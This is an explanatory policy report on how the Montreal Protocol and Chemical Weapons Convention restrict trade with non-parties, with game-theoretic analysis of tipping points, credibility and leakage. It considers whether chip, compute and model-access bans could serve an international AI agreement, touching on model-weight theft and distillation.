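# Trade bans on non-parties in the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether they could work for AI agreements

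## What is a trade ban on non-parties, and why might an AI agreement want one?

A trade ban on non-parties is a treaty rule that forbids members to trade certain goods with states that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains one, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which outlaws chemical weapons. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Nobody can make a state join a treaty, yet every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and only four states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The trade bans are one possible explanation. Others are money, extra time for poorer countries, military pressure and regional rivalries. An international agreement to limit AI could not force states to join either, so it matters how much the bans contributed to the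 membership of these two treaties.

### Parties, free riders and leakage

A party is a state that has bound itself to a treaty, and a non-party is a state that has not. A state that signs a treaty usually only declares its intention to join. It becomes a party when it ratifies the treaty, which means confirming its signature, often after a vote in parliament. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, so it is still a non-party. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

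*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) explains that a treaty creates no duties for a country outside it unless that country accepts them in writing. A trade ban is consistent with this rule because it binds only the parties, who must stop their own exporters and importers from trading the banned goods with non-parties. A non-party loses part of its foreign trade even though the ban places no duty on it.

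Parties to an agreement may want a trade ban to deter free riding, in which a state benefits from the agreement without bearing its costs. The ozone layer is an example. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, spread through the whole atmosphere and thin the ozone far from where they escaped. If most states give them up and pay for new factories and redesigned refrigerators, the ozone layer recovers over every country, including those that gave up nothing. A government that stays out gets nearly all of the benefit and avoids all of the cost. If enough governments stay out for this reason, the ozone layer won't recover.

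Leakage makes things worse. When the parties produce fewer CFCs, people still want refrigerators, so the price of CFCs rises and factories in non-parties can produce more to meet the demand. Some of the emissions that the parties cut then happen elsewhere. De Anzizu adds that industries in the party states lose business to competitors who face no limits, and that companies have less reason to look for substitutes.

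Wildlife traders have exploited non-parties in a similar way. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets a party accept a non-party's papers if they are comparable to the treaty's own permits, and traders began sending otherwise forbidden goods through non-parties to make them look legal. In 1994 the parties agreed to accept such papers only from non-parties that had told the treaty's secretariat which of their authorities were responsible. So a treaty can regulate trade with non-parties without banning it. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is closer to a ban. It forbids waste shipments to and from non-parties, but a party may make a separate agreement with a non-party if the standards are no weaker than the treaty's.

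### Two aims

According to De Anzizu, trade rules for non-parties are meant to give countries a reason to join and to stop outsiders from profiting by staying out. A ban can achieve one of these aims without the other.

A trade ban puts pressure on a small country that imports all its CFCs, even though it has no CFC industry to contain. If the parties stop selling to it, it will eventually run out of CFCs for its refrigerators, and joining starts to look attractive. A large country that makes its own CFCs and exports the surplus may not lose enough from the ban to change its mind. But the ban still contains its industry, because its factories can no longer sell to the parties and a manufacturer in a party state gains much less by moving there.

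The two aims can also conflict. A country that loses its supplier may build its own plant instead of joining, in which case the ban has created new production outside the treaty. And a ban among parties doesn't stop non-parties from supplying each other.

Membership figures are evidence about the first aim only. Judging the second requires knowing how much of the restricted activity took place outside the treaty, and how much would have taken place there without the ban.

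### The two treaties

States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It sets timetables for cutting the production and consumption of listed chemicals, its "controlled substances". The first were CFCs and halons, which are gases for fighting fires. Amendments have since added many more, including, from 2016, a group of refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, a guide from the World Trade Organization, Article 4 bans trade in controlled substances with non-parties after set deadlines, unless the parties find that the outsider is complying anyway. Membership became universal in 2009, when East Timor ratified. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) counts 198 parties to the Vienna Convention, the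 framework treaty to which the Protocol belongs, and the Protocol has the same members. (The number is higher than that of UN members because it includes the European Union and a few states outside the UN.)

Other incentives besides the trade ban may have contributed to this universal membership, which De Anzizu presents as a consequence of the ban. According to the WTO guide, the negotiators saw broad membership as one of their main problems and worried in particular about whether developing countries could afford to comply. The treaty gave those countries later deadlines, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to help them pay. A developing country that joined in the 1990s therefore had at least two reasons to join besides the trade ban, and we can't tell from its membership alone which reasons mattered.

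The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its parties may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have, under international inspection. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, such as in dyes or pesticides, so the treaty cannot abolish them all. It puts the ones of most concern on three lists, each with its own controls, including limits on trade with non-parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties.

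A country that stays outside the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps a weapon, or at least the option of one, that its neighbours have given up, so it is not quite a free rider like a country outside the Montreal Protocol. The OPCW argues that the last few states should join because, as long as any country might hold chemical weapons, all others live under the threat of their use. A government that values the option for its own security will consider more than the price of imported chemicals when deciding whether to join.

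### What AI adds

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model learns through training, in which developers run it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Large-scale training and inference both require AI chips, which are specialised processors that perform many calculations at once. A developer can own the chips or use cloud computing, which means renting them over the internet from a company whose data centre may be in another country.

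Most users have neither the chips nor the weights. They have model access, which means they send requests to the owner's service, and the owner can cut them off. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download the weights and nobody can take them back. A group of states could therefore refuse non-parties chips, rented computing and access to models that are not already free to download.

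Their reasons for refusing would be the same two as before. If some states agreed to limit how powerful a model anyone may train, the others would share any resulting safety while their own developers carried on. Training could also move to them, along with chips, money and researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly outsiders would catch up in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt, and they define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably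 catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025 in a field that moves fast, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figures.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country. That is stricter than what protecting the ozone layer requires. Damage from CFCs adds up, so a small country that keeps using them does little harm, and a treaty that covers nine tenths of the world's production achieves most of its aim. But if one superintelligent system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single capable non-party could undo the restraint of all the other countries. If the dangers of AI are more ordinary and grow with the amount of use, an agreement can tolerate a few non-parties. How much a trade ban would have to achieve depends a good deal on which view is right.

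### Copying what the members built

An outsider could gain from a limit on AI by escaping it and also by copying the weights of a model that the members had built. The second gain has no real counterpart in the ozone case.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because running a model costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives figures for both. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model, known as inference, cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words. Prices and models have changed since, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.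 The thief would also need the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power for inference. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. Computing power is a more serious obstacle for anyone who wants to run a large model for many users.

A stolen cylinder of CFCs is soon empty, whereas a stolen file of model weights can be copied any number of times and does not wear out. While developers race each other, a stolen model still falls behind within months. An agreement that held training back would make theft more rewarding, because the best models would stay the best for longer and stolen copies would keep their value longer.

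Weights are files that a company can guard. For leading models they run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice than a small one. Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, points out that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They are also worth stealing, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so an outsider with a stolen model might be better placed to train the next one itself.

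### What is known about theft

Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only, but the weights were soon posted on the internet forum 4chan and spread from there, according to a summary of news reports in Longterm Wiki's *Meta's LLaMA Language Model Leaks Online, Raising Misuse Concerns*. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta, because the company had already given out copies. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model whose performance approached that of GPT-4. RAND counts one certain case, and perhaps a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of a leading model.

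Theft by an intruder of weights that a developer was trying to keep private would be a different matter. The only cases RAND named in 2024 were the Meta and Mistral leaks. The short list offers limited reassurance, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a company that lost one might not notice or might prefer not to announce it.

The fear of such a theft rests mainly on what spies and criminals have done to other computer systems. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and listed ways to steal weights. It generally included a method because someone had used it successfully against a real system, though for a few it relied on expert judgement or on accounts of attacks that are not public. The list is good evidence that theft is possible, but we can infer little from it about how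 often anyone has tried to steal a leading model's weights, or how often an attempt would work.

Copying without theft of the weights is better documented. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which made development faster and cheaper. The accusation comes from a rival government. Distillation is also only a partial substitute for stealing a model, because the company still needs chips to train its own model and continued access to the one it is copying. The owner can withdraw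 that access, but it cannot take the model back from someone who holds the weights. Withdrawing access does not always work, since the agencies say the Chinese companies got around American developers' regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

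## What does the Montreal Protocol forbid its members to trade with outsiders?

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol covers four kinds of trade with non-parties, listed here roughly from most to least restricted. The parties ban all trade in the controlled substances themselves. They also agreed to ban imports of six groups of products that contain CFCs or halons. They considered a ban on products made with the controlled substances but no longer containing them, and dropped it. They promised only to discourage exports of the technology for producing the substances.

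*Article 4*, as agreed in 1987, left industrial countries free to sell CFCs to non-parties. The current, amended version bans those sales. The treaty's secretariat, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Ozone Secretariat, publishes both versions.

### The chemicals

The 1987 text required parties to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within one year of the treaty's entry into force, by 1 January 1990. The controlled substances were then five CFCs and three halons. An import ban puts no pressure on a non-party that only buys CFCs. Putting pressure on such a country requires an export ban, and in 1987 only the developing-country parties agreed to one.

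The original text barred Article 5 countries from exporting controlled substances to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. These are developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the substances per person per year, and they originally had ten extra years to make their own cuts. Other parties could keep exporting, and for them the negotiators relied on a rule about how a party counts its consumption.

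The treaty limits how much of each group of chemicals a party produces and also how much it consumes. Consumption here does not mean what people actually use in a given year, which would be hard to measure. Each party calculates it from a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The party first multiplies each quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, so a tonne of a more destructive chemical counts for more. The 1987 version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* contains the formula and one exception. From 1 January 1993, a party may not subtract its exports to non-parties.

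Suppose a party produces 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports none and exports 30 tonnes to a non-party. Before 1993, its consumption is 100 + 0 − 30 = 70 tonnes. From 1993, it may no longer subtract the exports, so its consumption is 100 tonnes, although its own factories and households still receive only 70. If its limit is 70 tonnes, it is now 30 tonnes over. It can comply by cutting production to 70 tonnes, and then either sell all of it at home or keep exporting 30 tonnes and leave its own customers with 40.

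If the non-party joins, the exporter may subtract the 30 tonnes again. The rule was meant to give exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Exporting to non-parties also becomes harder as the limits fall. Since 1996 the limit on CFC consumption in countries outside Article 5 has been zero, apart from a few essential uses, so any new CFCs that such a country made for a non-party would put it in breach even without an export ban.

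The counting rule would have done little to restrain Article 5 countries, whose own limits were still years away. That is probably why the negotiators gave them an outright ban instead.

The London Amendment of 1990 removed the difference. Every party that accepts it must ban exports of the original CFCs and halons to non-parties as of 1 January 1993, the day the counting rule started. The counting rule therefore had little effect on those parties. A party that had ratified only the original Protocol could still export to non-parties, but those exports counted toward its own consumption. The rule remains in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 3*.

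### Products that contain the chemicals

*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (NUS Centre for International Law, 1987, consolidated text) defines controlled substances to include CFCs in a storage cylinder but not CFCs in a finished product. A ban on the chemicals alone would therefore have let a factory in a non-party fill refrigerators with CFCs and sell the refrigerators to parties.

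Article 4 required the parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs or halons and then to ban imports of those products from non-parties. A party that objected to the list did not have to impose the ban.

A working group of the parties met in Nairobi in December 1990 and started from a long catalogue, which UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) reproduces. Besides refrigerators it includes car dashboards, shaving cream, aircraft de-icer and party noisemakers. The group recommended choosing products by the quantity of CFCs and halons in trade, and by how easily officials could recognise the product and detect the chemicals in it. The parties adopted a much shorter list in June 1991. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D* (1991) contains six groups:

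- air conditioning units for cars and trucks, including units already in a vehicle
- refrigerators, freezers, dehumidifiers, water coolers, ice machines, air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are chemical mixtures for making plastics such as polyurethane foam

The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year from then to ban the imports. Personal and household belongings are exempt.

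The ban also does not cover products shipped empty. An air conditioner that runs on CFCs but crosses the border without any gas does not contain a controlled substance, and the working group concluded that restricting it would require a change to the Protocol. Limits on the supply of CFCs in party states narrow this gap, since the unit must still be filled on arrival. A refrigerator that arrives without coolant still falls under the ban if its insulating foam contains CFCs.

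A manufacturer in a non-party could avoid the product ban on its own by giving up CFCs. It could then export its products, such as refrigerators, freely while its country stayed outside the treaty. The ban could therefore reduce CFC use without adding a member. The working group discussed how far the trade rules would lead companies in non-parties to switch so that they could keep selling on world markets.

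The product ban covers only imports. Article 4 does not stop a party from selling CFC refrigerators to a non-party, so a country without a CFC industry could stay outside the protocol and still buy them, though it would have trouble getting the gas for repairs. In 1997 African countries proposed controls on exports of such products, complaining that imports, including used refrigerators, were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology. The OECD study reports that the parties adopted a recommendation but no binding rule.

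The parties never drew up product lists for the chemicals they added to the treaty in 1990 and 1992. According to the same study, these chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the products could start. The main producing countries had also joined by then, so the parties decided that the ban would take more effort than it was worth.

### Products made with the chemicals

Factories also used CFCs in ways that left little or nothing behind in the product. Electronics manufacturers used them as solvents, and food companies used them for flash-freezing. The 1990 working group put foam for food packaging and cushions in the same category. These goods were so varied that a ban on them would have threatened non-parties' exports far beyond the chemical and refrigeration industries.

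Article 4 gave the parties five years to determine whether this ban was feasible, without committing them to adopt it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's standing group of technical experts, studied the question, and its co-chair Stephen Andersen presented the findings in Geneva in 1993. According to UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993), the panel found that a wide variety of products kept no trace of the chemicals, while others kept traces that were very difficult to detect. The best detection method was gas chromatography, which separates a sample into its components, but the panel expected many administrative, technical and regulatory problems if countries tried to use it for this purpose. According to the OECD study, the panel concluded that the cost of detecting such small amounts would greatly outweigh the benefit to the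 ozone layer.

The panel also reasoned that countries might complete the phase-out before any detection system was running, and that almost every country that could export such goods had already ratified the Protocol. It was therefore weighing the cost of detection against a problem that would soon disappear. If several large exporters had still been outside the Protocol, the parties might have accepted a more expensive system or a cruder one, such as asking manufacturers to certify that they had not used CFCs. However, a certificate from a factory that no party can inspect is weaker evidence than a test.

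The parties followed the panel's advice at their meeting in Bangkok later that year. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, they declared the ban not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly. Four years later, the OECD study still described a revival of the ban as possible but unlikely.

Detection was a problem again with methyl bromide, a pesticide for fumigating soil, warehouses and ships. Traces may remain in crops, but it is practically impossible to verify whether someone used the chemical while growing, storing or shipping them. When the parties agreed in 1997 to ban trade in methyl bromide with non-parties, they left out agricultural products. The ban does cover the cans and cylinders in which the pesticide is sold.

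### Technology, aid and credit

Neither the original 1987 text of Article 4 nor the amended version bans parties from selling a non-party the technology to build its own CFC plant. The 1987 text obliged parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for producing and using controlled substances. The amended text requires them to do so "to the fullest practicable extent".

The protocol is firmer about public money. A party may not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports to non-parties of equipment, plants or technology that would help produce the chemicals. A company could still sell a CFC plant to a non-party if its government allowed the sale, but that government could not back a loan to the buyer or insure the seller.

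Both duties exempt equipment for containing, recycling or destroying the chemicals, as well as technology for developing substitutes. Such exports reduce emissions whether or not the buyer's country has joined.

Governments seem to have found the duties on technology and public support harder to carry out than the import ban. By the Nairobi meeting in December 1990, most of the parties present had banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties or had taken steps towards doing so. Only a few reported that they had implemented the other duties, and others described concerns or difficulties. The meeting report does not explain the difficulties, but one may have been that governments had no clear way to tell whether they had done enough to meet a duty to "discourage".

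### Non-parties that comply anyway

Paragraph 8 lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the country fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4 itself, and the country has submitted data to prove it. The 1987 text exempted only imports from such a country. The amended text also exempts exports to it, which became more important once every party had to ban exports to non-parties.

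Because the country must comply with Article 4, it has to ban trade with other non-parties, just as the parties do. Otherwise it could buy CFCs from the parties and pass them on to countries that don't limit them, or send those countries' CFCs to the parties.

The exemption offers little to a government that wants the benefits of the protocol without its obligations. An exempt country makes the same cuts and discloses the same figures as members, but has no vote at their meetings. A developing country would also forgo money from the Multilateral Fund, which helps members pay for compliance. The exemption makes the ban easier for the parties to defend, because they can argue that the ban targets uncontrolled production and use of the chemicals rather than a country's refusal to join.

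### Parties that have not accepted an amendment

Adding a chemical to the Protocol's list requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state could therefore have joined the original Protocol in 1988, kept its trade with the other parties, and gone on making the chemicals they added later. For a chemical already on the list, the parties can bring forward the deadline by an "adjustment", which binds all of them after six months.

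Paragraph 9, also added by the London Amendment, deals with this by treating a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not agreed to be bound by. A country can therefore be a party for the original CFCs and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical that the London Amendment added to the treaty. States that have accepted the amendment may trade those CFCs with that country within the treaty's limits, but not carbon tetrachloride.

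In the 1990s this definition covered many countries. According to the OECD study, 163 states had ratified the Protocol by 1997, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. So 47 members of the Protocol were non-parties for the chemicals in the London Amendment, and 91 for those in the Copenhagen Amendment. Today 197 of the 198 parties have ratified every amendment before the most recent one, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. An AI agreement would probably need a similar definition, because its list of restricted chips and models would go out of date faster than a list of chemicals.

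The most recent amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers the climate-warming refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). It took effect on 1 January 2019, except for its trade ban. The official notice, United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), sets the start of the ban at 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified by then. The parties have gradually allowed more time between the first limits on a chemical and the ban on trading it with non-parties:

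| Chemicals | First limits for countries outside Article 5 | Start of the ban on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs | July 1989 | January 1990 (imports), January 1993 (exports) |
| Ten more CFCs | 1993 | August 1993 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 1996 | January 2004 |
| HFCs | 2019 | January 2033 |

The delays may be longer partly because HCFCs and HFCs were substitutes for the chemicals that the parties wanted to remove first, so an early trade ban could have slowed the switch. When the parties agreed on limits for HCFCs in 1992, they left the question of trade open. A year later, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20*, they asked the technical panel to study whether a ban was feasible. Developing countries also start cutting HFCs at different times. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), gives start dates of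 2024 for most and 2028 for a second group. The limits will have started for every group of countries by 2033.

The Kigali Amendment passed the threshold of 70 ratifications long ago. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). China and India ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022, according to a list in the trade publication Cooling Post. The 22 that had not ratified were Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Iran, Iraq, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Libya, Monaco, Myanmar, Palestine, Qatar, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Ukraine, Uzbekistan and Yemen.

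Article 4 does not yet restrict trade in HFCs with these 22. If any of them are still outside the amendment in 2033 and have not obtained an exemption under paragraph 8, the states that have ratified it will have to stop trading HFCs with them. The 176 ratified before the ban had stopped any trade in HFCs, although the amendment specified when it would begin.

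## When does a trade ban make joining better than staying out?

A trade ban can bring states into a treaty without stopping any trade, if they expect it to hurt them as outsiders. Scott Barrett, an economist now at Columbia University, modeled this in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). In his model, identical countries choose whether to cut pollution, and companies sell the same product in every country. Barrett found that members could get every country to join, leaving no outsiders to ban, by combining a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders and a minimum participation clause. The threat is credible if the members would find it worth carrying out, and the clause means the treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

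Without a ban, each country does better by polluting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions change the decision to join into something closer to a coordination game, in which a country wants to join if many others do.

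### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, 100 identical states are considering a treaty to cut a pollutant. Each state saves 4 by staying out because it avoids the cost of cutting its own pollution. It benefits from other states' cuts whether it joins or not, so those benefits don't affect its choice.

Now suppose that the members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider would lose 10 if all the world refused to trade with it. If m states are members, it loses

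10 × m/100

| Members | Saved by staying out | Trade lost by staying out | Better choice for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | Stay out |
| 30 | 4 | 3 | Stay out |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 60 | 4 | 6 | Join |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | Join |

The tipping point is 40 members. Above that, every outsider does better to join, and each new member increases what the remaining outsiders lose by staying out. Below it, members do better to leave. With 30 members, for example, a state that leaves saves 4 and loses less than 3 in trade, so members keep leaving until none are left. The same ban can therefore lead to 100 members or none, depending on how many states join at the start.

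Paying states to join can lower the tipping point. If each state that joins receives 2, staying out saves only 2 on balance, and the trade loss matches that saving at 20 members instead of 40.

But if the first 20 members paid 2 to each of the other 80, the total would be 160, or 8 for each of the 20, on top of the 4 that each already gives up by joining. They would agree only if universal membership were worth more than 12 to each of them. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's payments shifted the difficulty in this way, from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs.

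He also sees a moral reason for the payments. Some countries damage the environment but have little interest in protecting it, and he doubts it is fair to threaten them with sanctions unless someone covers their costs.

The cost of joining can also fall because companies find substitutes. Stephen Andersen, who later co-chaired the Montreal Protocol's technical panel, hosted an event on alternatives to CFCs just before governments signed the treaty. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he recalls that companies had almost nothing to present. After the signing, they looked again and found more alternatives than they had expected. In the example, the cost of 4 would shrink after the first states join, which would lower the tipping point for the rest.

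### Getting past the tipping point

No state in the example wants to be among the first 40 members. A minimum participation clause removes most of the risk of joining early. If the treaty takes effect only when 45 states have ratified it, the first state to ratify has no obligations until 44 others follow, so it cannot end up cutting its pollution almost alone. Once the treaty takes effect, each of the 55 remaining states would save 4 by staying out but lose 4.5 in trade, so it joins.

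Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret this clause as a way to get past a tipping point created by the trade ban. The consumption requirement fits that reading, since an outsider loses more when large markets close. But even without a trade ban, a government might want the same clause to avoid making cuts while the biggest polluters made none.

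A clause that delays a treaty until enough countries have ratified it does little without a penalty for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took effect only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Barrett (2008) concludes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that this did little to change anyone's behaviour. The United States stayed out and faced no trade ban.

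Barrett and Dannenberg tested the clause in a laboratory. Groups of players voted on whether to make free trade with each other conditional on contributing to a shared good. Under one rule, a single vote in favour committed the whole group. Under the other, the link took effect only if it won a majority, whose size depended on the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often under the single-vote rule, but when they did, they were less likely to end up with everyone contributing. Overall, players were better off under the majority rule, especially when they had little to gain from trade compared with the shared good.

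So a minimum participation clause risks preventing the agreement from ever starting. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that states would get past a tipping point just because it is in their interest. In theory, the height of the tipping point should have made no difference, but groups did better when trade mattered more and the tipping point was therefore lower.

### Would the members carry out the threat?

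The example so far leaves out the ban's harm to members, who also lose customers and suppliers. If the ban would hurt them more than it helped them, outsiders could expect them to drop it.

A dispute over steel shows how a credible threat can work. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs of its own on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both Republicans and Democrats hoped to win in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett points out that the EU never had to impose its tariffs, because the Americans believed it would.

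The Kyoto Protocol had a weaker threat than a trade ban. If a country broke the rules, members could suspend it from trading emission permits. But suspending a large seller would raise the price for members that needed to buy permits, and suspending a large buyer would lower the price for members that sold them. Either way, some members had a reason to oppose the punishment.

Barrett adds that more severe punishments are usually less credible because they cost more to carry out. This is a problem for a treaty with costly obligations, since only a severe punishment will outweigh what a country saves by staying out.

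The number of members also matters. As it grows, a ban hurts outsiders more and members less, which makes the threat of a ban more credible. Suppose, still in the invented example, that trade between any two states is worth 0.1 to each of them. With 45 members, an outsider loses 4.5 from the ban, but each member loses 5.5 because it gives up trade with 55 outsiders. With 90 members, an outsider loses 9 and each member loses only 1.

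A ban may also benefit members directly by preventing leakage, which makes free riding worse. Barrett considers this benefit the main reason the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade was credible. In the example, if each outsider's exports did more than 0.1 of damage to every member, the members would want to stop the trade even if the ban persuaded nobody to join.

Barrett wrote in 2008 that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had never been imposed, because the threat had been enough. This is slightly overstated, because most of the parties at the 1990 Nairobi meeting already had import bans in place or on the way, and there were still non-parties that the bans could affect. His broader point still holds, since very few countries soon remained outside the treaty for the ban to apply to. This doesn't establish that the ban caused the others to join, a question that econometric studies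 have tried to answer using ratification dates.

A state might also escape a ban by joining and then ignoring the rules. Barrett therefore argues that the threat must also cover members that cheat. He expects cheating to be easier to deter once states are deterred from staying out. A member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so a punishment large enough to keep states in should also be large enough to make them comply. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and according to Barrett the hint worked.

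### When an embargo does not help

*Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2014) tests the threat of a trade ban under less favourable conditions. Its model has ten countries, which produce and burn fossil fuel and trade with each other. Nine have signed a climate agreement, and the tenth is deciding whether to join. If it refuses, the nine can stop all trade with it. The countries form two groups of five, which differ either in how much fuel they want or in how much climate change harms them.

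Eichner and Pethig compared the tenth country's choice with and without the embargo, and found examples of all four possible results:

| | Joins if the others threaten an embargo | Stays out even so |
|---|---|---|
| Would join under free trade | Embargo unnecessary | Embargo counterproductive |
| Would stay out under free trade | Embargo effective | Embargo ineffective |

An embargo is counterproductive when the countries are alike, or nearly so, and climate damage is low. In this model, identical countries trade only if their climate policies differ, so the only trade is between the nine members and the one non-member. An embargo therefore ends all trade. Without trade, the non-member prefers to stay out, although it would have joined under free trade.

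The embargo worked only when the two groups differed enough in their demand for fuel. The members could then still gain from trading with each other, while the outsider had nobody to trade with. But even then the threat was not credible, because one group of members was always worse off with the embargo than without it.

Payments among the members solved this problem in a small share of the cases. The members that gained from the embargo compensated those that lost, so all were willing to carry it out. These payments are different from payments to newcomers for joining, and a treaty might need both.

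These results come from simulations, and Eichner and Pethig warn that different numbers might change them. Two of their assumptions also make a ban look weaker than it may be. First, their embargo covers all trade, which costs members far more than refusing to trade in a few chemicals and products. Second, they treat a threat as empty if even one member would lose by carrying it out. But a government may accept a modest loss because the treaty obliges it to, and because other states will trust it less if it breaks its word. Even so, credibility seems to depend heavily on the details. Eichner and Pethig note that Barrett published another model in 1999 in which a trade ban would have been effective but was not credible.

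### Starting with too few members

A state that joins has to stop trading with everyone still outside. Including that loss raises the example's tipping point a long way, to 70 members. With 40 members, an outsider loses 4 in trade by staying out. Joining would cost it 9.9, made up of the 4 it would have saved by not joining and 5.9 in lost trade with the other 59 outsiders. With 70 members, staying out costs 7 and joining costs slightly less, at 4 + 2.9 = 6.9. Paying each joiner 2 lowers the tipping point to 60.

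Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, studied a similar problem with tariffs instead of a ban. Earlier studies had found that quite low tariffs on outsiders could bring every country into a climate agreement, but most assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg object to the same assumption in the best-known proposal of this kind, economist William Nordhaus's "climate club", because a promise not to retaliate is not credible.

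When Hagen and Schneider allowed outsiders to retaliate, they found a threshold. For N identical countries it is a coalition of

(N + 1)/2

members, or just over half. Above the threshold, the tariffs give countries an additional reason to belong. Below it, they make belonging less attractive than it would be with no tariffs at all.

A member of a small coalition does most of its trade with outsiders, all of whom now tax its exports. If it leaves, it escapes those tariffs and faces only the tariffs of the few remaining members. Each departure increases the share of the remaining members' trade that faces tariffs, so more of them leave, until there is no coalition. Adopting sanctions can therefore break up a coalition that would have lasted without them.

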